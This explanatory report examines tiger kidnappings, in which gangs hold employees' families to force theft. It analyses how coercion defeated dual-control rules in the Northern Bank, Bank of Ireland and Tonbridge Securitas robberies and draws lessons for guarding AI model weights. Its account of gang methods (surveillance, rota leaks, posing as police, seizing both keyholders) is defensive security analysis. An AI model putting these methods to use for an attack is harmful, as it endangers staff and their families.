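# Tiger kidnappings and duress attacks on dual-control safeguards

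## What is a tiger kidnapping, and what was dual control built to stop?

In a tiger kidnapping, attackers seize a person, or someone dear to them, to force that person to commit another crime, usually against their own employer. In a typical case, a gang holds a bank employee's family at home overnight. In the morning the employee goes to work as usual, opens the vault and hands over the money, and the gang lets the family go.

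Banks and cash depots have long relied on dual control, a rule that two authorised people must act together to reach an asset. Some proposals for protecting AI model weights use the same idea. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Dual control protects well against a dishonest employee, but much less well against an honest one whose children are being held at home by armed men.

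### What counts as a tiger kidnapping

The Police Service of Northern Ireland, which recorded 16 cases in 2009, uses a definition given in the Organised Crime Task Force's *2010 Annual Report & Threat Assessment* (2010). Under it, a gang abducts or holds a hostage, or claims to have done so, to make another person help with an immediate theft or give up some other ransom from a business or institution. The loss therefore falls on an organisation, and there need not be a hostage, provided the employee believes there is one. Skelton (2005), an officer in the Northern Ireland police's Organised Crime Branch, had earlier used a looser definition that also included taking a ransom from a relative, a crime that is hard to tell apart from ordinary kidnapping.

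In a kidnap for ransom, the captors want money from the victim's family. Tiger kidnappers use the threat of violence to turn somebody else into a criminal, a distinction the security consultancy Control Risks makes in IFSEC Insider's *Eye of the tiger* (2008). Tiger kidnappings also differ in timing, usually starting at the employee's home in the evening or at night and often ending by the next day. The journalist Neil Hodge, writing in late 2007, cited figures from another firm, Clayton Consultants, that more than 80% of ransom kidnaps last between 24 and 48 hours and that 85% of kidnappings happen on weekday mornings, while the victim is driving to work or school.

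An armed robber points a gun at whoever is behind the counter and takes what that person can reach in a few minutes. A tiger kidnapper can hold an employee's family somewhere else, so the employee walks past guards and colleagues as if arriving for work. Blackmail also works at a distance, but a blackmailer typically threatens to reveal a secret or do some harm later, so the target has time to stall or call the police. An employee whose family is being held has very little time to do either.

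UK law has no offence called tiger kidnapping. Control Risks describes the term as a label for a collection of offences, and prosecutors charge the individual offences. Police in Northern Ireland caught three men before a planned attack in October 2009, and the men received nine years for conspiracy to rob and false imprisonment, according to the Organised Crime Task Force's *2011 Annual Report & Threat Assessment* (2011).

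In October 2006, RANE, a risk-intelligence company, described tiger kidnapping as a twist on the proxy bombings of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which took hostages to force other people to place truck bombs at chosen targets. Skelton's description of Northern Ireland's robbery gangs as terrorist-based groups with skills "honed in terrorism" is consistent with that account. But the earliest recorded crime that fits the description of a tiger kidnapping is a bank case from 1972, early in the Northern Ireland conflict, so it is unclear whether the bombers had the idea first. The IRA may have contributed practice and personnel more than the idea itself. British police coined the name in the 1980s because a tiger watches its prey for a long time before it pounces, and the term spread during the 1990s.

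### How the crime unfolds

The crime has four phases: watching, seizure, the forced act and release. Control Risks found that gangs generally watch employees for a long time to learn how they move between work and home. Gangs abandon many attempts at this stage. The seizure usually takes place at the employee's home. For the forced act, the gang either goes with the employee to the workplace or sends the employee in alone to fetch the money and bring it to an agreed place. The gang usually releases the hostages once it has the money.

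RANE's account of a fortnight in Ireland in October 2006 gives an idea of how much the details vary:

- In Sion Mills, County Tyrone, armed men held a businessman's family while he went to his premises for the money. They got about $18,000.
- In Dundalk a gang took a supermarket manager from his shop, kept him overnight and drove him back in the morning, where they also held two employees who had just arrived. No relative was involved.
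- Elsewhere in County Tyrone three armed men broke into the home of a post office employee and took away her friend. She delivered the cash to another member of the gang, who then released the friend unharmed.
- In west Dublin a gang tried to abduct a woman after her husband had left for work. Another relative heard the struggle and confronted them, and they fled.

Police have had some of their clearest successes during the watching phase. In the October 2009 operation in Northern Ireland, officers arrested three men with handguns, cable ties and balaclavas in a field near the intended victim's home, and a fourth inside the house. Control Risks regards the period before the attack as the most important for prevention, because the gang needs so much time before it can attack.

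Control Risks found that senior managers were the least likely to be able to provide the access a gang wanted. The people more at risk were at supervisor level, such as counter clerks and office managers who routinely handle the cash. In an older study for the RAND Corporation, *Major Crimes as Analogs to Potential Threats to Nuclear Facilities and Programs*, Reinstedt and Westbury (1980) reviewed 121 sophisticated or high-value crimes and found that the victims of coercion usually had both authority and access. The two findings are consistent if "authority" means authority over the vault, which bank staff some way below the top often hold. An employer that allocates protection by seniority will therefore probably miss the staff who need it.

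Control Risks reports that gangs have at least three members, and in some cases 15 to 20. Belgian police spoke of three to five. The offenders are mostly local people who use local knowledge, but in March 2011 police in Northern Ireland began an operation against a gang that had travelled from England to find its victims there. Most cases also involve some inside knowledge, according to a summary of the full Control Risks report in the trade magazine Professional Security. The consultancy uses the term broadly, to cover anything from a bribed guard to an employee who talks too freely about work in a pub or a taxi.

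Perhaps the most useful of Control Risks' findings comes from several cases in which offenders forced an employee to describe the security features and then entered the building without the employee. Most of these attempts failed, often because the offenders could not turn off the alarms or open the safes. Gangs therefore seem to need the employee present, as well as the information. Control Risks calls the employee the human "key" and recommends taking that key out of the building where possible, by having people elsewhere control the opening.

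Gangs often carry firearms but rarely use them, and they usually do not kill their hostages. Even so, according to the Professional Security summary, most victims do not return to their workplace, and many suffer panic attacks, agoraphobia and loss of sleep.

### How often it happens

Nobody has a good count of tiger kidnappings. Control Risks, using figures from the UK's Serious Organised Crime Agency, gives seven UK cases in 2001 and 20 in 2006. Its article describes this as a 100% increase, but the increase is about 186%. Hodge quotes the same consultancy as reporting a 300% rise between 2003 and 2006, which is consistent with these counts if there were about five cases in 2003. With numbers this small, the percentage depends heavily on the starting year.

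Belgium is a more extreme example. Hodge repeats a claimed rise of 1500% and a figure of 29 cases in the banking sector in 2006, apparently 91% of the total. Those figures imply a total of about 32 cases, up from two. But the Belgian federal police had already counted 25 cases in 2005, 11 of them against banks, according to Expatica's *Police concern over 'tiger kidnapping' cases* (2006). Cases do seem to have increased from 2005 to 2006, mainly against banks, but by far less than sixteenfold. Of the 25 attempts in 2005, 21 succeeded.

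In 2009, after a large robbery at the Bank of Ireland, the Irish politician Charlie Flanagan said that tiger kidnappings were happening almost once a week, which would be about 50 a year. The official figure for 2009 is six, according to a written answer by the justice minister in Dáil Éireann (2013), the lower house of the Irish parliament. The official figures are lower partly because they cover only staff of companies that had signed up to a set of Tiger Kidnapping Protocols, so they probably miss a fair number of cases. They include four incidents for the whole of 2006, while RANE's article alone mentions four in the Republic between August and mid-October of that year, one of them at a supermarket. Even so, missed cases seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between six and 50.

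| Year | UK | Northern Ireland | Republic of Ireland (protocol companies only) | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7 | | | |
| 2005 | | | 1 | 25 |
| 2006 | 20 | | 4 | 29 (banking sector) |
| 2007 | | | 5 | |
| 2008 | | 12 | 2 | |
| 2009 | | 16 | 6 | |
| 2010 | | 8 | 8 | |
| 2011 | | | 7 | |
| 2012 | | | 1 | |
| 2013 | | | 2 (to November) | |

The columns measure different things, so they should not be added together. It is also unclear whether the UK figure includes Northern Ireland. In a separate article from about the start of 2009, Professional Security reported a police total of 55 actual or attempted kidnap-robberies in Northern Ireland since 2004, or roughly 11 a year. If the UK figure includes them, a region with about 3% of the UK's population had roughly half of its tiger kidnappings. In the same article, a senior detective said that the crime was becoming "less and less frequent",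 but the count for 2009 was a third higher than the one for 2008. The totals are small enough that one active gang could produce an apparent trend, and Irish police believed in 2006 that some of the cases were connected.

News reports do little to fill the gaps. The Journal's *Five-year crime stats show significant rise in tiger kidnappings* relies on a rise from 74 to 146 recorded incidents in Ireland between 2005 and 2009, but those numbers cover all kidnapping and related offences. The Journal's later *There were 25% more kidnappings in Ireland last year* (2016) is more careful. It gives a total of 155 for 2015 and explains that the category includes both a tiger kidnapping of a cash van at Dublin Airport and much less serious incidents. Every count is also probably too low, because reporters often describe these crimes as robberies or heists, a gang that gives up during the watching phase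 leaves nothing to record, and victims who have just robbed their employer may hesitate to go to the police.

The fall after 2010 looks real in both parts of Ireland. The Organised Crime Task Force's *Annual Report 2012* (2012) still listed tiger kidnapping as a principal threat, but the introduction to its *Annual Report & Threat Assessment* (2013) describes the level as low. The Task Force had counted the halving in 2010, from 16 to eight, among its successes. Arrests made before a kidnapping took place could explain a good part of that drop, though the Task Force did not try to show that they did.

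None of these police counts runs past 2013. The best later evidence is indirect and comes from Belgium, where the banking federation Febelfin recorded one bank robbery of any kind in 2021, against 44 ten years earlier. Febelfin attributes the drop to branches now keeping hardly any cash, according to Belga News Agency's *Just one bank robbery occurred in Belgium in 2021* (2022). In the 2021 robbery, in Charleroi, five robbers took the staff hostage and emptied the safe. If Febelfin is right, robberies fell more because there was less to steal than because defences against coercion improved, so the decline is no reassurance to anyone who still relies on two keyholders to protect something very valuable.

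### Dual control and the dishonest employee

In the simplest form of dual control, a bank vault has two combination locks. The branch manager knows one combination and the head cashier knows the other. Each is a keyholder, someone who holds one of the keys, codes or approvals needed to reach an asset. If the cashier decides to steal, she can open only her own lock, so she can't get into the vault alone.

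A split key similarly divides a single secret between two people. The bank might give each person half of an eight-digit code. This is a bit worse than having two locks, because someone who knows four digits has only 10,000 possibilities left to try instead of 100 million. Cryptographers can split a digital key so that one part on its own reveals nothing about the whole.

Under both arrangements, the vault stays shut when the head cashier is ill. Organisations therefore often use a quorum, or k-of-n rule, which lets any k of n keyholders open a vault or approve an action. If any two of five keyholders can open the vault, the bank can still open it when three are away, but ten different pairs of people could also rob it.

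Dual control relies on two people being unlikely to turn dishonest together. As an invented example, suppose each keyholder has a 1% chance of being willing to steal, independently of the others. The risk is 1% with a single keyholder, and 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, with two keyholders who must both take part. Under the two-of-five rule, the chance that at least two of the five are willing is about one in 1,000, which is ten times higher than for the strict two-person vault but still ten times lower than for a single keyholder.

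Collusion, where keyholders choose to break the rule together, is harder in practice than this arithmetic suggests. Two willing thieves still have to find each other. One has to raise the subject, and if he has misjudged his colleague he may lose his job or go to prison.

Some evidence supports the assumption. *The Perfect Heist* (Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues, 2015), a study for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, examined 23 very large thefts and attempted thefts and identified 27 insiders. Only three were existing members of an organisation whom thieves had recruited, and the study attributes this to the risk that the person approached will refuse and alert the authorities. Only one of the 23 heists, at a safe deposit centre in London, had more than one willing insider. There, the owner conspired with a customer. This evidence is limited because the sample is small and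 was selected for size and sophistication, and a lone insider may only mean that one was enough.

### What changes when the keyholders are honest

Under coercion, keyholders break the rule because of a threat to themselves or to others. The arithmetic above no longer holds, because the two keyholders' failures are not independent. One gang can cause both by holding two families on the same night, even if neither keyholder would ever have stolen anything.

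To a rough approximation, the chance of losing the contents of a two-person vault is p² + c, where p is the chance that any one keyholder is dishonest and c is the chance that a gang manages to coerce both. Vetting, background checks and good pay all reduce p. They do nothing to c. With p at 1%, the first term is one in 10,000, so if c is as high as one in 1,000 then nearly all of the remaining risk comes from coercion and hiring more trustworthy people will barely change it. (These numbers are invented too, and given the state of the statistics nobody could supply real ones.)

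In the Sandia study, coerced insiders were the largest single group, making up 11 of the 27 insiders, or 41%. Heists with coerced insiders were rarer than heists with willing ones but involved more insiders each, as one would expect if willing insiders mostly act alone and coercion reaches several people at a time. The 41% does not measure how common tiger kidnapping is, because Lafleur and colleagues also counted employees who gave in to a direct threat during a raid. Reinstedt and Westbury had already found in 1980 that crimes using coercion were very successful, though much of their information came from newspapers and journals.

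A coerced keyholder who opens the vault is doing what the authorities recommend. Belgian police urge victims of tiger kidnappings to cooperate with their captors and to observe carefully what happens, so they can help the investigation afterwards. This is sensible advice for keeping people alive, but it means a security plan cannot count on the keyholder to resist.

The gang may not need to seize the second keyholder. Control Risks notes that where a site has dual control over its safes, gangs look for an employee who can persuade colleagues to give the necessary access. Someone the colleague works with every day tells her that his family will die unless she enters her code, even though nobody is pointing a gun at her. Two keyholders who work in the same building and know and like each other may therefore provide little more protection than one. Control Risks concluded from its case studies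 that time locks and on-site dual control, which can deter other crimes, are less effective against tiger kidnapping.

RANE, however, recommended two-person opening specifically as a defence against tiger kidnapping, reasoning that the kidnappers would then have to carry out two operations at once or pick another target. For each extra household, a gang has to do more surveillance beforehand and control more people in different places, and a neighbour or relative has more chances to notice. That may well be enough to stop the kind of gang that took $18,000 in Sion Mills.

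But this is an argument about cost, and its strength depends on what is in the vault. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a paper on the security of nuclear sites, Bunn and Sagan (2014) warn that even reliable insiders can be coerced. Their example is the robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004, almost two years before RANE gave its advice. Two managers had to work together to open the vault, and the thieves took both managers' families hostage and left with about £26 million.

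## How did the Northern Bank robbers get past two keyholders?

The Northern Bank robbers seized both keyholders and sent them to work, which satisfied the vault's two-person rule. The public record is unusually full for a tiger kidnapping because prosecutors later accused one of the keyholders of being involved, and the court heard a month of evidence before the case collapsed.

The vault was in the bank's cash centre, in the basement of its Belfast headquarters. The centre supplied 95 branches and hundreds of cash machines, and it took in exceptional amounts of cash on Monday 20 December 2004 because of Christmas, Pogatchnik (2004) reported for the Associated Press. The rule required one managerial and one supervisory keyholder. On that day's late shift, these were Kevin McMullan, an assistant manager, and Chris Ward, a junior colleague, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank official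 tells of threats to kill wife*.

### From Sunday night to Monday night

The prosecution gave the fullest account of the sequence in its opening speech at the 2008 trial, which The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears* covers at length. At about 10pm on Sunday 19 December, a group of men came to Ward's home in Poleglass, on the western outskirts of Belfast. They collected the family's mobile phones, disconnected the landline and said that nobody would be hurt if everyone did as they were told. They told Ward that this was about his job and to fetch his work clothes. Some left with him, while the others kept his parents, his brother and his brother's girlfriend in the house.

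That same evening, men dressed as police officers came to McMullan's house near Loughinisland, a village in County Down about 20 miles away. They said a relative had been in an accident and they needed him to identify the body. Once inside, they put a gun to his head, tied up McMullan and his wife Kyran (Karen in some reports), and drove her away. McMullan told the court that the men repeatedly threatened to "damage her beyond repair", and that he believed them.

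The gang then brought Ward to McMullan's house and told both men what they would have to do. Police said the gang questioned them separately and already knew a lot about the bank, according to The Independent's *Bank robbers posed as police to fool families*. Neither could safely lie about how the vault worked, because he did not know what the other had said.

(Some later accounts swap the two men's homes. The court reports put Ward in Poleglass and McMullan near Loughinisland.)

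On Monday the two men arrived at work separately at around noon, carrying mobile phones the gang had given them, and did their ordinary jobs for the afternoon. McMullan later testified that he sent staff home early so that he and Ward could empty the vault (Irish Examiner, *Northern Bank staff sent home ahead of robbery, court hears*).

Shortly after 6pm Ward, following instructions by phone, filled a holdall with £100 and £50 notes, walked to a nearby bus stop and gave the money to a man waiting there. Cameras recorded Ward leaving at 6.19pm and returning at 6.28pm. Reports of the sum range from about £1 million to £1.2 million. Police believed the gang used this as a trial run to check, before risking its van, whether anyone had raised the alarm.

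At 7.05pm a white van reversed along the street beside the Northern Bank, and it left seven minutes later with the first load, according to a prosecution lawyer in The Irish Times' *Court hears of duty rota swap before bank robbery*. The van came back for a second load after 15 minutes, according to the prosecution's opening speech, or after an hour, according to RTÉ's *Ward acquitted of Northern Bank robbery*. The hour is more likely, because two passers-by told traffic wardens about a suspicious van in that street at 8.10pm. Police first put the loss at £22 million and later at £26.5 million.

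McMullan and Ward drove to Ward's house, where McMullan expected to find his wife, Kyran, but she was not there. The men guarding the Ward family left at 10.15pm, with orders that nobody was to contact the police until 11pm. Others in the gang had burned Kyran McMullan's car and abandoned her in a forest in the snow. Northern Ireland Secretary Paul Murphy told Parliament in *Statement by Paul Murphy on the Northern Bank robbery* (2005) that she had hypothermia by the time she found help. Police learned of the robbery at about 11pm, almost four hours after the first load had gone, and RTÉ reports that its scale did not become clear until close to midnight.

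The Northern Ireland police, the British government and the Independent Monitoring Commission, which reported on paramilitary groups for the British and Irish governments, blamed the Provisional IRA for the robbery. The Commission concluded that the IRA's leadership had authorised it, according to extracts in The Irish Times' *International Monitoring Commission*. The IRA denied any part in the robbery, as did Sinn Féin, the party linked to it.

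No court has convicted anyone of carrying out the robbery. Prosecutors withdrew charges against two other men in January 2007, according to Village's *'No evidence' against final man accused of Northern Bank robbery*. The main news of 2026 has been a feature film set in the aftermath, which Clarke (2026) covers in *Christopher Eccleston on Chasing Millions*.

### What became of the safeguards

McMullan and Ward followed the two-person rule as designed, so a later check of the opening against the rule would have found nothing wrong. They were the right two people, on the right shift, one from each grade, and they used their own codes. Police said that no member of the gang went inside the bank.

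The second key did make the robbery take more people and effort, which the gang could evidently manage for £26.5 million. It had to take two homes on one night, guard one family for a full day, hold another hostage somewhere else, and find people for the bus stop and the van. The Independent put the gang at 20 people, the top of the range that Control Risks later gave for tiger kidnappings.

Having two keyholders may also have made it harder for either of them to call for help. According to the prosecution, when the two men were alone on the Monday morning, McMullan suggested calling the helpline number the bank had given its staff, and Ward strongly opposed the idea. Whatever Ward's reasons were, each man's family depended on the other man's silence. A keyholder coerced alone can decide to take a risk with his own family, but when there are two, the more frightened one can block a call for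 help and has good reason to do so.

McMullan had also attended a lecture about kidnapping the week before. The gang brought this up and told him to forget everything he had heard. It is unclear whether they knew what the lecturer had said, but once they had mentioned the lecture, McMullan had to assume that they would recognise anything it had taught him to try.

A guard can stop a stranger or question a nervous junior, but the guards had less reason to suspect McMullan, who was a manager in his own workplace. The gang had told him that he would have to be a fantastic actor. He told the court that a security guard came over to chat while he was standing in the loading bay beside two trolleys holding millions of pounds, which he and Ward had disguised as rubbish. *Man cleared of £26.5m bank robbery* (The Independent, 2008) reports that when the judge remarked that robbing a bank did not take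 dynamite, McMullan replied, "You just need to take someone's wife away from them."

Ward's barrister, Arthur Harvey, also alleged that the security contractor had failed to control who came into the building. If so, that was a weakness, but it probably made no difference to the robbery, because the only people who needed to get in were two employees with passes.

Harvey also put it to McMullan that a panic button was not connected and that the alarm at one entrance had never been active, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told*. McMullan said he knew nothing about either. These were a defence lawyer's assertions, and the trial ended before the court could make any finding on them. Even if the button had worked, somebody would have had to press it, and the gang had told McMullan that his wife would die if anything went wrong with the robbery. He did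 not know where she was, so he had no reason to think that the police could reach her first.

The cameras recorded nearly everything but did not prevent the robbery. They filmed the two men loading boxes of new notes into a lift, and later moving two large steel cages wrapped in black polythene. To someone watching live, this would have looked like two staff members moving things around the cash centre. One of the bank's two recording systems had been overheating, and police could not get its images for at least two months, according to News Sniffer's *26m bank trial shown CCTV footage*, an archived BBC report.

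The two passers-by came closest to stopping the robbery. The traffic wardens they had spoken to at 8.10pm telephoned the police at 8.13pm, and by 8.18pm two officers were walking along the street beside the bank. The van had gone, and the officers found nothing amiss and took no further action. The Irish Times' *IRA denies it carried out #22m Belfast bank raid* reported that police said they had come within about three minutes of catching the gang at work.

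That warning came from people nobody had threatened, whereas every alarm inside the bank depended on people the gang controlled. An earlier arrival might not have ended well, because the gang had told McMullan they would kill his wife if they did not get away, and they were still holding families in two places.

A short time delay on the vault would probably not have helped much either, because the gang controlled both men for a whole shift.

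Northern Bank printed its own banknotes, and after the robbery it announced that it would withdraw them and issue new ones in a different design and colour. Most of the stolen money was in new Northern Bank notes, and Murphy expected the change to reduce the value of the haul substantially. A company whose model weights are stolen has no comparable remedy, because it cannot make the thief's copy stop working.

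### Why the rota mattered

A two-person rule seems strongest when many people can hold keys and an attacker can't tell which of them will be needed. Suppose that a bank has five managers and five supervisors who can each hold a key (invented numbers). A gang that seized one manager and one supervisor at random would have a 1 in 25 chance of getting the pair on duty. But anyone who has seen the rota knows which two homes to go to.

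A rule written as "two of ten" counts everyone who could ever hold a key, which makes it easy to miss that the gang needed only the two people assigned for the Monday evening of the robbery. The bank had settled who they were by the previous Friday afternoon, when Ward finished the rota, so the gang had the whole weekend to act.

Many people could also see the rota. Harvey told the court that it hung on the inside of a door in the cash centre, visible to the 35 or 40 people who worked there and to cleaners, security staff and workers from a delivery company that made regular collections. But McMullan insisted that he had not known who the second keyholder would be until the gang brought Ward to his house, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seized banker denies knowing keyholder rota*. If that is true, the gang knew before he did that Ward would be working with him on Monday.

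So somebody probably passed on the rota, though that person need not have been a keyholder or even a willing accomplice. After the robbery, another bank employee told police that someone had approached him in a pub in September and asked about the cash centre, where he did not normally work. Control Risks warns about this kind of leak. If he had reported the approach at the time, the bank would have had about three months' warning that someone was interested in the cash centre.

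The bank could have waited until Monday morning to name its keyholders. A gang preparing on Sunday night would then have had to seize several more families, or seize two and hope they were the right ones. The delay would have inconvenienced staff and would not have helped if the gang had seized people after the announcement, but it would have denied the gang a weekend's notice of whom to target.

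### The case against Chris Ward

Police arrested Ward in November 2005, almost a year after the robbery. By the eighth day of questioning, they had held him without charge longer than any other suspect in Northern Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *Bank employee release refused*. Prosecutors then charged him with the robbery, and he stood trial for it and for two counts of falsely imprisoning the McMullans. He denied everything and said from the start that he was one of the gang's victims.

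Prosecutors argued that the gang got past the two-person rule because one keyholder, Ward, was willing and the other, McMullan, was coerced. Their case centred on the rota, which Ward was in charge of drawing up. They said he changed it late on the Friday to put himself on duty with McMullan on Monday. The two men were already due to work together that Wednesday, but prosecutors argued that a Sunday night was a better time to take over two homes.

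The rest of the evidence was circumstantial. Ward had missed a Sunday evening shift at his second job, in a social club, and had not answered his phone in the hours before the gang arrived. At McMullan's house he asked the gang for a beer and slept for part of the evening. On Monday afternoon he went out to collect a Christmas present from a jeweller's. Throughout the day the gang dealt with him rather than with McMullan, who was senior to him. The accounts the two men gave to police also differed in places.

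Prosecutors showed the court footage, already widely used in the media, of Ward walking out with the holdall. Harvey objected that they had chosen sequences that focused on Ward. He said that cameras had filmed virtually every moment of the day, and that much of the footage showed the two men "acting jointly".

The case against Ward failed because of evidence about the rota changes. Witnesses' evidence showed that other members of staff had played a central part in the changes, which the judge described as "a result of coincidence and chance", according to The Irish Times' *Prosecution service defends Northern Bank action*. The prosecution accepted that the change had been a chance decision by management. On 9 October 2008, before the defence had presented its case, prosecutors told the court they would offer no further evidence. The judge found Ward not guilty on all three counts and called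 the decision to stop fully justified. The prosecution service maintained that it had been right to bring the case on the evidence it had at the time.

The acquittal did not explain how the gang learned so much about the cash centre. McMullan said he had always believed that someone working there supplied the information, but nobody has shown who it was.

McMullan sent the staff home, loaded the cages, disguised the money and chatted to a guard beside it. Prosecutors treated him as a victim, and there is no reason to doubt that he was one, but a camera or an access log would have recorded the same things if he had been a thief. Evidence helps distinguish a coerced keyholder from a complicit one only if it is more likely in one case than in the other, and the physical acts of the robbery are about equally likely in both. Calm behaviour is weak evidence too, because the gang had ordered the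 men to behave normally.

The rota was different because it came before the kidnapping. Arranging to be on duty could suggest that Ward knew about the plan, since an unsuspecting hostage would have had no reason to do so. When the prosecution's lawyer withdrew the case, he called the rota fundamental to the inferences he had wanted the court to draw from the other evidence, including the beer and the jeweller's shop.

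An organisation that investigates a theft by checking who approved what is therefore likely to implicate honest people. Records made before the theft are likely to be more useful, such as those showing who changed a rota, when, and at whose request. Investigators might have answered those questions in the first week if they had had a dated note of each change, but they were not answered in court until almost three years after Ward's arrest.

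## In what other ways has coercion beaten a two-person rule?

The Northern Bank gang took over two households, but other gangs have succeeded by seizing only one employee or family. Some then relied on colleagues to cooperate because they felt sorry for that employee or were used to obeying him. Others waited at the workplace until the second keyholder came in.

If a keyholder coerced by a gang can often persuade a colleague to help, a second key protects against coercion much less than it seems to. For example, if nine in ten colleagues would help when he begged them to (an invented figure), the second key would stop only one such robbery in ten.

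### A photograph at the Bank of Ireland

On the night of 26 February 2009, six masked men with handguns took over a house near Kilteel, County Kildare, where a 24-year-old junior employee of the Bank of Ireland was visiting his girlfriend. They held the couple there with her mother and his five-year-old nephew, and one of the men hit the girlfriend over the head with a vase. Around dawn the gang drove the girlfriend, her mother and the boy away, tied together, and sent the employee to work.

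He worked at the bank's cash centre at College Green in central Dublin. The gang had told him which banknotes to bring and given him a mobile phone and a photograph of the family at gunpoint. He needed his colleagues' help to get at the money, so he showed them the photograph, and they helped. He carried out about €7.6 million in four laundry bags, drove to a railway station in Clontarf, and handed the money and his car to a gang member waiting there. The police first learned of the robbery, the largest bank robbery in the Republic's history, when he then walked into a police station. The hostages freed themselves about an hour later.

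The gang had not seized any of the man's colleagues, who could have called the police while he was filling the bags. The justice minister, Dermot Ahern, said that under the established protocols they should have done so before the money left the building. He also described the human being as "the line of least resistance" and asked how a gang could get so much money by targeting one man.

It is understandable that the colleagues helped, since a child might have died if they refused and the only loss from helping would be some of a large bank's money. Following the protocol meant putting a coworker's family at risk, with a few minutes to decide, while that coworker stood in front of them with a photograph. Many people would disregard the protocol in that situation, and it would be harsh to blame them.

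The bank's chief executive, appointed two days before, wrote to all staff to remind them of the procedures, which he said were there to protect them and their families. The reminder may have made an early call to the police more likely next time, but a colleague shown such a photograph would still have had the same access to the money and the same reasons to hand it over.

Police arrested seven people within a day or so and recovered €1.8 million. A court later sentenced one man to five years for handling some of the cash. As in Belfast, staff also came under suspicion. In January 2010 police arrested an unnamed bank employee because they suspected an inside job.

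### The manager at the door in Tonbridge

The Securitas depot in Tonbridge, Kent, stored banknotes for the Bank of England. At night the manager could not let himself in, because a control room operator decided who came through the entrance airlock. The door in effect had a two-person rule, with one person outside and one inside.

The company had expected that someone might try to abduct the manager, Colin Dixon, and had trained him to keep his address from his colleagues. If police stopped his car, he was to stay in it, pass out a note explaining his job and follow the officers to a police station. But when two men in police uniform pulled him over at about 6.30pm on 21 February 2006, he got out when they told him to. At 8.40pm two men posing as police officers told his wife that he had been in an accident, much the same story that the Northern Bank gang had used 14 months earlier. *Five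 men convicted of £53m heist* (Judd, 2008) reports that she screamed when she noticed music coming from the car's supposed police radio, and that the men forced her and her child into the car at gunpoint.

At 1.21am Dixon rang the bell at the depot with one of the gang beside him, who was still dressed as a police officer. The inexperienced operator looked out and saw the manager with a policeman. The operator should have asked why they had come in the middle of the night, but let both men through the airlock. The gang member then overpowered the operator, and Dixon, without waiting for an order, pressed the button that opened the gate to the gang's vehicles.

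The gang needed Dixon's authority for only a minute or two, to get through one door, and after that it could rely on its guns. His position probably still helped, because he told his colleagues, "Do whatever the bloke says, he's got my wife and child." This was an instruction from their manager as well as a plea from a frightened father. The gang tied up 14 workers, and nobody pressed an alarm.

The robbers took almost £53 million in 66 minutes, by Judd's count, and left behind roughly three times as much because it would not fit in their lorry. Before leaving, they locked the hostages in cash cages and warned the staff that the gang knew where they lived. About half an hour later, Dixon's child squeezed out between the bars and Dixon raised the alarm. He had waited because he was afraid the gang might return.

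One worker resisted in a way that could pass for clumsiness. When the gang ordered him to drive a power lifter, he kept crashing it until it was wedged between the lorry and the loading bay. The robbers had to carry on with a pallet mover, shopping trolleys and their hands. This slowed the gang, though nobody knows how much money it saved, and it was probably safer than openly refusing.

At the trial, the barrister for Lea Rusha, one of the accused, suggested that Dixon had faked his abduction and helped plan the robbery. Kent Online's *Depot manager 'was not inside man' in £53m heist* reports that the kidnapping of Dixon was charged separately from that of his wife and child, so that the jury could still convict on the second charge if it believed he had been involved. The prosecution replied that a gang with the manager on its side would have had all the information it needed and no reason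 to take his family.

The second half of that reply is weaker than it sounds, because a complicit manager might well want the gang to take his family as an excuse for what he did. The better evidence was a video that police found at Rusha's home, which recorded a secret trip to look at Dixon's house on 31 January, three weeks before the robbery. A gang has little need to spy on an accomplice's home. The gang also had a source inside the depot, Emir Hysenaj, a recently hired worker who had filmed the building with a camera hidden in his belt. As with the rota in Belfast, the most useful evidence about the keyholder dated from before the kidnapping.

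In January 2008 the jury convicted Rusha, Hysenaj and three other men of conspiracy to kidnap, to rob and to possess firearms. In a statement for the twentieth anniversary in February 2026, Kent Police described Dixon as a victim whom the gang forced to grant access. More than £30 million is still missing, and the investigation remains open.

The defence's story about Dixon seems to have been untrue, but it points to a real problem with dual control. If staff will reliably obey a manager whose family is in danger, a dishonest manager only has to invent the danger. Dual control is supposed to force him to recruit an accomplice, but by faking a kidnapping he can get honest colleagues to help him steal without knowing it. An organisation that wants its two-person rule to stop dishonest insiders therefore has a reason to guard against staff obeying out of sympathy, even if it thinks a real kidnapping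 is very unlikely.

### Waiting for the second keyholder

A gang that holds one keyholder can also wait at the workplace until the other arrives. The only clear account of this is unconfirmed. In BBoyd's *Bank employee family kidnapped* (2015), a thread on a bankers' forum, another user recalled a 2005 attack on their own credit union (a member-owned lender). Captors had held a vice-president and her daughters at gunpoint all night. The vault was under dual control, and seven employees came in before the one with the second half of the combination. By then, the user wrote, the captors had nine employees hostage.

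The user did not name or locate the credit union, or say whether the captors got any money. The account is at least plausible. According to CU Times (2016), a credit union trade publication, two robbers hid in woods beside a bank in Clarks Summit, Pennsylvania, in September 2014. When the manager and tellers got out of their cars, the robbers rushed them, forced them to open the vault, and took $156,000. It is unclear whether that vault needed two people to open it, so the case confirms only that robbers seize staff as they arrive. The Dundalk supermarket gang did much the same in 2006.

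If the forum account is true, dual control delayed the captors for part of a morning and put more people in danger. The captors couldn't reach the second keyholder at first, but that person was due to arrive within an hour or two without being threatened. A second key protects against such an attack only if its holder works somewhere else or learns that something is wrong before coming in. An all-clear signal might help arriving staff learn this in time, though the person giving it could be a hostage.

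### Attempts that failed

In 1992 a man posing as a Treasury agent got into the Los Angeles home of a Wells Fargo branch manager. He strapped what he said were bombs to the manager and his wife and sent the manager to fetch a briefcase full of cash. The manager drove to his branch and called the police at about 8am, and his staff closed the bank, as their procedures required, according to the Los Angeles Times' *5 Hostages Safe After Foiled Bank Extortion*.

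The police assumed that someone might be watching, so detectives and bomb technicians went to the bank in plain clothes and unmarked cars, and others watched the house from a distance for about three hours. The bombs turned out to be fake, and the man had left the house five to ten minutes after the manager did. The manager, his wife and their three children were unharmed.

A detective said the scheme was so loosely organised that the manager had ample opportunity to seek help. There was apparently only one captor, who couldn't guard a family and follow the manager at the same time. The far larger Northern Bank gang gave its victims much less opportunity. The Wells Fargo case is also only indirect evidence about two-person rules, because the manager raised the alarm himself before anyone asked a second keyholder for anything.

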